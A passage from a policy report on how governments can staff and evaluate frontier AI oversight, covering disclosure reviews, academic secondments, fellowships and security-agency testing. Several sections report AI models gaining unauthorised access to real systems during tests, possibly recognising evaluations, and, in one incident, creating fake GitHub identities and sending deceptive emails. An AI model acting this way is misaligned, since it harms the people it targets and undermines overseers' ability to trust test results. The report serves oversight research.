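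But the company does not always have the information itself. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap, previously unnoticed by Anthropic, in a classifier that automatically filters dangerous requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, points out that this led to a retroactive downgrade of the company's assessment for one category of chemical and biological risk. Penalties cannot make a company disclose what it has not discovered. A fine can encourage it to look harder, but the EU has to prove intent or negligence, and California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

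A second case shows what an informed outsider adds. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Its staff had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR. They contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The first disclosure was quick and apparently honest but incomplete, and the omission came to light because an outsider was going to read the raw records. A regulator that had accepted the July statement would have had no reason to ask for more.

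Requesting information also takes skill. For a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, METR (2026) saw five passages that the company had removed from the public version and then asked the company more than two dozen questions. One of METR's objections was that the model may have recognised when it was being tested, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A request under Article 91 has to specify the information sought, and someone who did not know that models can recognise tests would have no reason to ask about it.

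### METR's October 2026 review

The clearest test of the argument is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report, without the employee-like access announced that month, and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor edits after its comments but did not change their conclusions. Their position was therefore close to that of a regulator that has received a full written disclosure and has not yet tested anything.

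Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, and the outside reviewers' best guess was that this was right. Because the two agreed, an official without technical training could easily have looked no further.

Anthropic and the reviewers had different reasons, though. Anthropic argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment was very unlikely given how the company had trained and tested them, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if something did go wrong. The reviewers agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. This changes what a government should do next, because limited ability will stop being a reason for reassurance as models improve. An official who relied only on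 the word "low" might schedule the next review for a year later, when the main reason for that rating could already have stopped applying.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the true risk is high. If the company's method gives a result of "low" 90 per cent of the time when the risk is low, and 70 per cent of the time when it is high, then a "low" result should reduce the official's estimate only to about 16 per cent. The official might learn almost nothing from the report, even if it is long, honest and carefully argued. A reader would need to know how such tests fail to notice this problem, and a lawyer checking the report against a list of required contents would miss it.

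The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This counts in favour of compulsory disclosure, since anyone limited to the published report, as most readers under California's law are, would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. The reviewers also needed to know what good monitoring looks like to draw this conclusion from the examples.

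Two weeks later METR published a review of another part of the same report, this time with much deeper access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence behind its assessment of research at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain too. Interpreting such evidence therefore takes expert judgement even with nearly full access, and a government without experts would have to rely on the company's judgement.

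Beth Barnes, METR's founder and one of the three October reviewers, used to work at OpenAI. The review shows that people outside a company can find serious weaknesses in its disclosure, but it is not evidence that a team with no lab alumni would have found the same ones.

### The least expertise a disclosure regime needs

Disclosure reduces the number of experts a government needs, because companies run most of the tests and write up the results. The government still needs people to write requests as detailed as the questions a former company researcher would ask, and others to read the answers and judge whether the company's tests could have revealed a problem. Assessing claims about pathogens or network attacks requires subject specialists, whom governments often already employ. The government must also be able to order at least one independent test when an answer looks doubtful, though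 outside experts can carry it out, as Article 92 allows.

By a rough estimate, a regulator would need seven or eight full-time specialists to read companies' disclosures, not counting any testing or follow-up. Anthropic now publishes a risk report about twice a year, covering three broad areas of risk. If five companies did the same, a regulator would have 30 sections to review each year. Three people wrote METR's October review of one section. If each of them spent a month on it, which is a guess, 30 such reviews would take 90 person-months. The EU AI Office's safety unit is large enough to provide these specialists if enough of its staff know machine learning as well as cybersecurity. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the office should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, but those people would do much more than read disclosures.

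Not all of these specialists need to have worked at an AI company. People who test many developers' models learn much of what they need, including how results commonly mislead. One or two people who have worked on large training runs would still help, particularly in writing the requests. A regulator without them could start with the questions METR has already asked publicly.

A government can also test, at little cost, whether the people it assigns to read AI companies' documents can evaluate them well. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Both documents are public, so a regulator could give the February section to job candidates who have not seen the review, ask them what is wrong with it, and compare their answers with METR's.

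## Academics on joint appointments and temporary assignments

Universities employ many people who could read a company's risk report critically and who have never worked for an AI company. Few of them want to give up a permanent academic post for a government job, so they usually keep a university post while working for the government. Either the university remains their employer and lends them to the government, or they hold part-time posts at both.

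### How governments borrow a professor

The main American mechanism is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), which lets federal agencies take staff on temporary assignment from universities, federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) and non-profits, but not from for-profit companies. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy with the Institute for Law & AI, November 2025) explains the rules.

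A professor must have worked for the university for at least 90 days before a temporary assignment to a federal agency. The agency and the university negotiate who pays, and the agency can cover all, some or none of the cost. The first agreement lasts up to two years, and the parties can extend it once by up to two more. After four continuous years, the professor must return to the university for at least twelve months. The work can be full-time, part-time or as needed. The professor may lead a project but may not carry out a federal employee's annual appraisal. Federal conflict-of-interest rules generally apply even to professors who formally remain university staff, and after the assignment these professors may not advise the university on the work they did for the government.

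Setting up one of these arrangements typically takes three to six months and sometimes a year. An agency's first agreement with a university is the slowest, because lawyers on both sides have to approve the terms. One expert told the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that academics sometimes struggle to get leave from their universities even with plenty of notice.

NIST also takes guest researchers, who generally stay on their home institution's payroll while they work on a NIST project. In December 2025 CAISI offered "guest researcher arrangements" alongside ordinary federal jobs, but its notice did not specify their length, the pay, or what access guests would have to unreleased models. The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026 would add research-security rules for temporary fellows from outside the federal government, according to congress.wiki. Such rules usually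 deal with foreign ties and the theft of research. The bill has been in the Senate since February.

In a British secondment, much as in an IPA assignment, the university keeps paying the salary and the department normally reimburses it. A professor who takes a part-time post has a separate contract with the department. AISI has put academics in senior positions from the beginning. Yarin Gal, who leads a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director of its forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, in 2023. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, later became a research director at the institute. Both kept their university posts.

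### What one professor costs

The best cost figures come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the American agency that funds university research. It has long used IPA assignees to help choose which projects to fund. In *Human Capital*, its budget request for 2025, NSF asked for $91.69 million to pay about 311 assignees, or roughly $295,000 each. That covers salary, benefits and a living allowance, but not travel.

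| Item | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and benefits, after the university's contribution | $275,000 | $550,000 |
| Living allowance | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Research trips to the home university | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $305,000 | $610,000 |

The travel figure is an estimate, adjusted for inflation from the roughly $6,900 per assignee that NSF spent in 2012, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cost Associated with NSF's Use of Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignees* (2013). The university normally contributes at least 10 per cent of salary and benefits, which here would be about $30,000 a year.

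However, a professor on assignment is not fully available. NSF lets its staff spend up to 50 working days a year on their own research, and 93 per cent of the assignees in the audit used that scheme. If a professor takes all 50 days and needs three months to learn evaluation work, a two-year assignment provides about 1.4 years of productive work, at roughly $430,000 per productive year. That is nearly twice the cost of a recruit at the top of AISI's pay scale who can do expert work from the start. A four-year assignment would still cost about $400,000 per productive year, because the professor would take the research days every year. A machine-learning professor could well cost more, since NSF's average covers every field of science.

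The audit also found that assignees cost $36,448 more a year than permanent staff in similar jobs. Higher salaries accounted for less than half of the difference. The rest was mostly living expenses, travel and benefits, plus up to $10,000 a year to replace consulting income they had given up. The auditors suggested that assignees work from home more. That would suit a professor who designs tests, but not one who handles secret intelligence or a model whose developer restricts access.

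The extra money lets the agency bring in people whom federal salaries would not attract. Assignees are not subject to the federal pay cap, and one of them earned $301,247 in 2012, when the highest federal salary at NSF was $179,700.

Another possible advantage, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is that universities might keep paying their staff, which would make an assignment almost free to the government. NSF's experience with assignments of a year or more is discouraging. Its *IPA Rotator Study* (2022) reports that when NSF asked universities to contribute 15 per cent of salaries voluntarily, few did. NSF has required 10 per cent since 2020 and grants waivers to universities that cannot pay. The institute mostly had in mind assignments of days or weeks, which a university could more easily afford to subsidise.

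Temporary staff are also easy to cut. In a May 2025 memo, NSF (2025) set a target of reducing its temporary workforce from 368 people to 70. AIP's *The Week of May 12, 2025* (2025) reported that the remaining posts were to focus on AI and a few other presidential priorities, so an AI specialist had a better chance than most of staying. But a testing centre that relied mainly on borrowed professors could lose most of its expertise in one budget round.

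### The EU's panel and its scientific adviser

The EU uses a small amount of time from many experts. The European Commission appointed the 60 members of its Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026, almost a year after it invited applications. In its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), the Commission asked for a PhD or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one listed area, such as model evaluation, cyberattacks or the measurement of training compute. At least four-fifths of the members should come from the EU or associated countries, with no more than three from any one country. They serve renewable two-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. Most work at universities, and the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a Cambridge professor.

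Panel members do not get a salary. The Commission pays them for work that the AI Office requests and that they write or contribute to. Otherwise they can claim only expenses. If each member gave ten days a year, which is a guess, the panel would supply 600 days, or the work of fewer than three full-time staff. The panel can tell the AI Office whom to ask about almost any technical question, but it cannot replace a team that runs tests every week.

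When the panel sends the AI Office a formal alert about a model, the office has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, how far people can still monitor what models do, and AI that improves itself.

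Alessandro Abate's post as lead scientific adviser involves much more continuous work. The job advertisement, quoted by Euronews (2025), asked for someone to lead the EU AI Office's scientific approach to general-purpose AI, particularly its testing of models. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel urged the Commission to look outside its own staff, arguing that the adviser would influence whom the office hired and that good scientists would be reluctant to join under a weak one. The Commission chose an outsider, but only about twenty months after applications closed. Meanwhile, it had put Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy, in charge of the safety unit (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

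The terms of Abate's appointment are unclear. The European Commission said that he "joins the AI Office from" Oxford, while the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* still describes him as its Professor of Verification and Control. Neither announcement specifies how long the appointment lasts or whether he is on leave or works part-time. In November 2026 the Commission still listed him as a member of the Scientific Panel. If that list is up to date, Abate both advises the AI Office and belongs to the body that sends it independent alerts.

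### What academics do well

Academics are often strongest on measurement. Someone has to decide whether a set of questions tests the intended ability, whether a second model grades the answers reliably, and how much uncertainty to attach to the score. CAISI's December notice included projects on all three.

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview shows where such advice would help. Ten attempts at the cyber range left the model's true success rate very uncertain. A statistician could have worked out beforehand that estimating a rate near 30 per cent to within ten percentage points would take about 80 attempts. AISI could then have decided whether the extra precision was worth eight times the computing bill.

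University departments are also strong in the theory of machine learning, in attacks that make models misbehave, and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Abate works in verification, where researchers try to prove that a system will stay within set limits. This is far harder for a frontier model than for a small, well-specified controller, but the habit of stating exactly what a test has established is useful for any model.

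Academics tend to be weaker on elicitation and on explaining surprising results from the largest models, which universities can rarely afford to train and may struggle to test at length. Joining a government evaluator solves part of this problem by giving them computing power and access to unreleased models. A year of testing those models would teach a good researcher a lot about elicitation, but it would take up half of a two-year assignment and would not provide experience of a large training run.

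Pace is another difficulty. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns that academics are less used to operational urgency and that theoretical knowledge can be hard to apply in an emergency. A professor used to spending a year on a paper may have only a week or two for even a routine test before a model's release. It would make sense for professors to design the tests and check the statistics, and for permanent engineers to run the tests.

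### Company grants, credits and part-time jobs

Academics are less likely than lab alumni to own stock in an AI company, but they can depend on one in other ways. A company may fund a professor's doctoral students or provide free computing credits that the research group needs to study large models. Some professors also work for a company part-time. Summerfield, for example, worked at DeepMind alongside his Oxford post before he joined AISI.

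People usually reply that disclosure and recusal can deal with such ties. The EU's rules for its panel go further and exclude anyone who works for an AI provider or has a contract with one, from the time of application until the end of the term. Candidates must also declare jobs, consultancies and research support from the past five years if they came from organisations with an interest in the panel's work. The declaration covers non-monetary support, which would include computing credits, and support for the candidate's research institution. The Commission publishes the declarations of those it appoints.

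These rules leave two gaps. A company grant to a university seems to require disclosure but not to disqualify the professor, because the contract is with the university. Former employees of AI companies can also join as soon as they leave, and Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, both formerly of OpenAI, are on the panel. The panel is therefore an example of independence from the companies' current payrolls, but some of its expertise still comes from their former employees.

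In the United States, federal employees generally may not take part in official matters that affect their own or their employer's financial interests. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, describes a 2017 report in which an inspector general urged NSF to tighten its controls, including those meant to keep assignees away from grant proposals on which they had a conflict of interest. Congress also ordered NSF that year to improve how it records and handles temporary staff's conflicts, according to PolicyRisk's *Personnel oversight*.

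Recusal works well when the task is to test one company's model. A professor with a Google grant can leave the testing of Gemini to a colleague and test Claude instead. Recusal works badly when the task is to set a general standard, such as the score at which a model counts as dangerous, because the standard affects every company. It also fails if the professor is the only person on the team who understands the method.

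Disclosure forms also capture little about future interests. A professor with nothing to declare today still has a reason not to offend a company whose computing credits they will need after returning to the university. A government could weaken that incentive by paying for the group's computing during the assignment and for a year or two afterwards. That would add to the cost, but a government can afford to replace a research grant, unlike compensating a recruit for giving up $40 million in stock.

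### A reserve for emergencies

The rules for temporary assignments suit planned work. In an emergency, such as the theft of a frontier model or an attack that uses one, officials might need outside specialists within days. A professor first contacted that day might not arrive until the emergency was over. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates that even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year.

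The think tank's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would choose specialists from universities, companies and non-profits in advance, obtain security clearances for them and train them together in regular exercises. In a crisis they would serve for short periods as "special government employees", a status with lighter conflict-of-interest rules for people who work only part of the year. Their pay and job protection would be similar to those of military reservists. The think tank suggests housing the corps in the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST.

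Preparing people in advance would remove most of the delay, but it would not resolve their conflicts of interest. If the crisis involved a particular company's model, the reservists who knew that model best would probably work for the company, and the lighter rules would apply when their conflict was greatest. Academics would be useful for checking the company's account of events, but many AI doctoral students in the United States are foreign nationals, who generally cannot get a security clearance.

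An agency could start a small version of the corps now by signing IPA agreements with professors who would work only when called, and by beginning their clearances. But a university can end such an agreement at any time, and might do so in a crisis, when it needed its own experts. It is also unlikely to let a large part of its AI faculty leave at once.

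## Science and technology fellowships as a way into government

Fellowships bring younger specialists into government for a year or two, often before they have worked for an AI company, and some then stay. Professors on loan to government are expensive, and most return to their universities. Non-profits run several of the American fellowship programmes and arrange the fellows' funding, while the federal government runs others and employs the fellows as temporary staff.

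### From application to permanent job

The Horizon Fellowship is a non-profit programme with a strong focus on AI. It places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies at federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon selects, trains and pays the fellows, and helps match them with a host. The host supervises them and decides what they work on, but pays them no salary. *Horizon Fellowship*, a page on the grants website Grantable, lists a stipend of $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows, plus $15,000 for health care and up to $6,000 for training and moving. A full fellow therefore costs Horizon up to $134,000 in the first year.

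The US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in December 2025, is the largest of the government programmes. *Human Resources (HR) Bulletin #274, FY26* (2026) describes how the programme's hiring process works in the Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI. Applicants take a standard technical test, then go through a résumé review and pass-or-fail interviews. Those who pass go on a list that agencies share. The agency that picks a fellow from the list employs, pays and supervises them. The appointment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it to four. Pay ranges from $150,000 to $200,000, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Launches US Tech Force to Recruit Early Career Talent*.

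A Tech Force fellow has no right to a permanent job at the end. *US Tech Force*, by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), proposes giving fellows "non-competitive eligibility", which lets an agency hire someone for a permanent post without opening it to the public. Former Peace Corps volunteers already get this. A House bill from November 2026 would also speed up tech fellows' move into permanent jobs (Newhouse 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

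Fellows cost much less per productive year if they stay longer. Suppose an agency pays a fellow $175,000 a year before benefits, and the fellow needs a year to learn evaluation work. If the fellow leaves after two years, the agency has paid $350,000 for one productive year. If the fellow stays for four, each productive year costs about $233,000. A professor on a two-year assignment costs about $430,000.

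### How quickly the Tech Force filled its places

OPM wanted 1,000 fellows in place by September 2026. By mid-April it had offered agencies the names of more than 700 candidates. In late May, agencies had hired about 200 people, but only about ten had started work (FedScoop, *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*, 2026). About 60 were at work in June and 500 in mid-November (Alder, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026). Scott Kupor, OPM's director, said the programme was "going really well".

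The central tests and interviews seem to have gone faster than the steps inside each agency. In May, the housing department's chief information officer praised the candidates and said he would take 50 to 100 of them if he could, but his department was just starting the background checks. The Energy Department's chief information officer also complained that onboarding took a long time. LawAI recommends interim security clearances, which can save months by letting people start work while the full investigation continues.

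Tech Force brought in 500 people in eleven months, which is a lot by federal standards. The previous administration's AI hiring drive brought in about 250 in a year. But the government has also been replacing people it lost. Nearly 20,000 technology employees left in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026), or about 40 for every Tech Force fellow now at work.

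### Programmes that grew, shrank or closed

The Trump administration ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme in 2025. Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed after Trump killed the federal fellows* (2025) describes it as a building block of the civil service for decades. But OPM chose the finalists and left them to find an agency that would hire them, and in the programme's last ten years an average of half never got a federal post. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and their slow hiring gave candidates time to take other jobs. LawAI warns that the Tech Force has a similar structure.

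The Presidential Innovation Fellows, a programme for more experienced technologists, has survived on a smaller scale. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs it, placed 17 fellows in ten agencies in 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026). In 2024 it placed 21 in 14 agencies and planned a second group for AI (GSA, *New cohorts of Presidential Innovation Fellows will focus on high-impact priorities, AI*). Fellows serve for one year, which they and the agency can extend to two.

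GSA also runs the US Digital Corps, a two-year programme for people early in their careers. It received more than 2,000 applications in 2024 and accepted 70 people. GSA (2024) said that more than 40 of them would work on AI-related projects, but this does not show how many had trained in AI. In early 2026, LawAI still described the 2024 intake as the most recent, and its members were due to finish that summer.

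The non-profit programmes have kept going or grown. The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and planned to place another 35 in 2026, its largest group yet, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, lists 15 fellows in its 2026 group in *Where They're Serving*. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) places scientists and engineers in all three branches of government through its Science and Technology Policy Fellowships. For 2026–27, AAAS added a group working on AI in Congress, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). It also began offering placements outside government, in non-profits, think tanks and companies.

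### Fellows who can write policy and fellows who can test a model

Most of the non-profit fellows do policy work. At TechCongress they write legislation, prepare hearings and explain technical issues to members of Congress, according to America's Future (2026). A fellow who understands AI can do a lot of good there, for instance by keeping a caveat about a test result in a briefing or drafting a law that gives a regulator the access it needs. But a congressional office has no unreleased models to test and nobody to teach a fellow elicitation.

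The government programmes mostly produce software. Digital Corps fellows improved the website where agencies look up approved cloud services, built a public dashboard on organ transplants and modernised PubMed Central, a large archive of medical papers. The Presidential Innovation Fellows' 2026 projects include work on rules for reporting cyber incidents and on preparing the Department of Veterans Affairs to use AI. The Tech Force lists AI implementation, new applications and data modernisation among its projects. LawAI points out that the list omits AI evaluation and argues that adding it would attract good candidates, because such experience is very hard to get outside government.

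An engineer who can modernise PubMed Central could probably learn to build and maintain software for testing models within months. Learning to elicit a model's capabilities and interpret surprising results would take longer, and the fellow would need experienced evaluators to learn from. AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* lists NIST as a host, and a biologist placed there as an AAAS fellow could judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work.

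CAISSI could use the Tech Force now without a new law. Commerce's rules already allow AI work, and OPM can exempt the posts from limits on staff numbers. CAISSI would have to add its own selection test, since a general coding test shows little about whether someone can design a fair evaluation. It would also have to pay the fellows, and ten at $175,000 each would cost $1.75 million, more than a sixth of its annual budget. The route should already be widening for cybersecurity specialists, because Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) directed OPM to expand it.

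### How many fellows stay

The programmes publish figures that look alike but count different things.

| Programme | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US Digital Corps, 2026 graduates | 87% | Graduates continuing in full-time government jobs |
| US Digital Corps, 2022 intake | 97% | Fellows retained over two years, the length of the fellowship |
| Horizon | 100% | Fellows who finished and stayed in policy or public service |
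| Presidential Management Fellows, last ten years | About 50% | Finalists who got a federal post at all |
| US Tech Force | None yet | The first fellows started in May 2026 |

The 87 per cent figure comes from *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort*, by the Digital Corps' director, Kuang (2026). It is the most useful of these figures because it covers only government jobs, and it means that about 62 of the 71 graduates stayed. At that rate, a testing centre that hired ten such fellows would keep eight or nine after two years. But the figure dates from the week of graduation and excludes anyone who quit earlier. People with two years of evaluation experience would also get better outside offers than people who had redesigned a government website.

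Horizon's 100 per cent figure comes from Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment written for donors, which also says it is too early to judge the effect on fellows' careers. Fellows who moved to think tanks count as successes. The version that Horizon gives applicants, in *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, also includes fellows who went on to graduate study. That is reasonable for a programme that wants more expertise in public policy, but a government cannot use the figure to predict how many fellows it would keep.

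### The dispute over who pays for fellows

Fellowships that provide government with free staff raise the question of what their donors get in return. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, incubated the Horizon Fellowship and gave it almost $3 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave the most, $11.8 million. Another $14 million came through two organisations that manage charitable accounts for other people, so the filings do not show who decided to give most of that money.

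Critics say that these donors, who share a particular view of AI, have placed sympathetic advisers in the offices that write AI policy. Some also object to the donors' ties to AI companies; Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy called the idea of a financial motive misguided and said that many of the groups it funds do not share its concerns about catastrophe. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon said that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors have varied politics, and that the host decides what each fellow does. The same article notes that some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation and the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

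Horizon's reply deals with instructions to fellows, but a donor could influence policy without giving any. Horizon chooses whom to train, and a host that wants a free AI adviser can pick only from those people. The critical essays suggest that Horizon does not select for a single view, but there are too few of them to show how much views vary across the whole group.

Donor influence is a greater danger in policy work than in testing, because a capture-the-flag score does not depend on who pays the evaluator. Donors' views could still affect which risks a team tests first. The government could end the dispute over donor funding by paying the fellows itself. At $134,000 each, Horizon's 35 new fellows would cost at most $4.7 million a year.

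### Company staff on leave

The Tech Force also brings industry staff back into government. OPM's list of partners includes OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google's public-sector business, but not Anthropic. Partner companies can nominate employees, and OPM hoped to recruit more than 100 managers this way to lead teams of younger fellows. By late May 2026, about 15 were in the hiring process and the first was about to start.

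These managers take unpaid leave and keep their jobs at the company. Federal law forbids outside pay for government work, so OPM asked the Justice Department whether they could also keep their unvested stock. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) concluded that they generally could, because the company had awarded the stock for earlier work. The opinion assumed that they would stay out of any matter affecting their company and would hold no policymaking posts. It also assumed that the company was large and publicly traded, with a varied business, and did not consider stock in start-ups.

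Ethics lawyers quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) objected to the DOJ opinion. Richard Painter, who advised the George W. Bush White House on ethics, said that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" there. Cynthia Brown, of a watchdog group, asked why the government was replacing its own staff with people who might still be "beholden to an outside employer". OPM replied that the opinion gave much-needed clarity and would help it recruit talented people for short periods.

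This arrangement removes one of the main obstacles to lateral hiring for a testing centre, the loss of unvested stock, but it weakens the centre's independence further. Even a recruit who has resigned from OpenAI may still feel loyal to it, and one on leave also expects to go back. An employee on leave could not test OpenAI's models, and a damaging finding about a rival's model might also raise the value of their stock. They could more safely build general testing software or train colleagues. Younger fellows have a milder conflict of interest, since OPM plans a job fair with the partner companies when their two years end.

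In July 2025 Britain announced a smaller scheme, the Open-Source AI Fellowship, which puts AI engineers in government for a year. Meta funds it through a $1 million grant to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The fellows build tools for public services and do not evaluate frontier models, so there are no test results for Meta to influence. But Meta stands to gain if officials get used to building on openly available models, because it has released such models.

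## Using the technical staff of national security agencies

Fellows have to be taught evaluation, but security agencies already employ experts in one large part of it, breaking into computer systems and defending them. The main American agency is the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its British counterpart is GCHQ, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the body that advises British organisations on cyber defence.

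Tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Some look for unknown flaws in software and already hold security clearances, which a new recruit might wait a year for. The agency also has secure computers and knows what foreign hackers are trying to do. Its renamed AI centre works on protecting models and their training data from attack and theft, according to NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*.

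Technical staff from national security agencies are cheap for a testing programme to borrow. Suppose one earns $195,200, the ordinary federal maximum, and needs three months to learn how AI models behave. Over a two-year assignment, the salary comes to about $223,000 per year of productive work, before benefits, which is roughly half the cost of a professor on assignment. The bigger drawback is that this person stops doing intelligence work.

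The agencies also have technical gaps. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in May 2026 a chip shortage was hampering the CIA and the NSA in testing the newest models on classified networks. The NSA has also needed help from Anthropic, about six of whose engineers worked on its premises to put the company's Mythos model to use, according to Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary of *Financial Times* reporting. A government that uses these agencies' staff to avoid hiring former AI company employees may therefore end up relying on current ones.

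### Questions that suit a security agency

AISI declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network, because the practice network it used had no defenders. The NSA is better placed to find out. It has used Mythos to test the defences of American military networks, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), citing The New York Times. The NSA's vulnerability researchers can also tell whether a flaw a model finds is new and how much damage an attacker could do with it.

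These agencies' technical staff are also well suited to evaluating protections against model theft. To judge whether a company could keep its model weights from a foreign intelligence service, an evaluator has to know how such services break in, and much of that knowledge is secret.

Misaligned behaviour is a worse match, as AISI found when Mythos 5 went beyond a cyber test and affected real people. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in the incident, two of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the models created fake identities on the software-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. A good hacker could reconstruct each step from the logs, but it is harder to explain why the models turned from the test to real targets. AISI's researchers do not fully know, and MLex reported that they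 are studying the incident as a problem of both cybersecurity and alignment. Explaining the models' behaviour takes people who can vary a model's instructions and training and see what changes.

Signals-intelligence agencies have no special knowledge of social harms, such as a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager. They would also be a poor choice to study these harms, because the work could involve reading citizens' private conversations.

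### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, giving the NSA a formal role in model testing. The order's third section sets out the process.

First, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, must build a classified set of tests to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". NIST has only a consulting role. Because the tests cover only hacking, a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold.

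The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA and several White House officials. A developer can ask for a decision on a model it is still building, but it cannot opt out of being assessed. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate" and provides no appeal. The NSA can hardly test an unreleased model unless the developer hands it over, so designating a model without the developer's consent matters mostly for models already available.

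Next, the developer of a covered model can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together. This early release may come well before the public one. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, an earlier draft allowed 90 days. By AISI's estimates, 30 days is enough for automated tests and some expert red-teaming, but leaves little time to retest after the developer fixes a problem.

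Nothing in this section of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, the order states. A developer can refuse access and release its model anyway. But this clause limits only that section, and the government has other powers. For example, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models about ten days after the order.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources will be available to build the benchmark.

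### What the administration has built since the deadline

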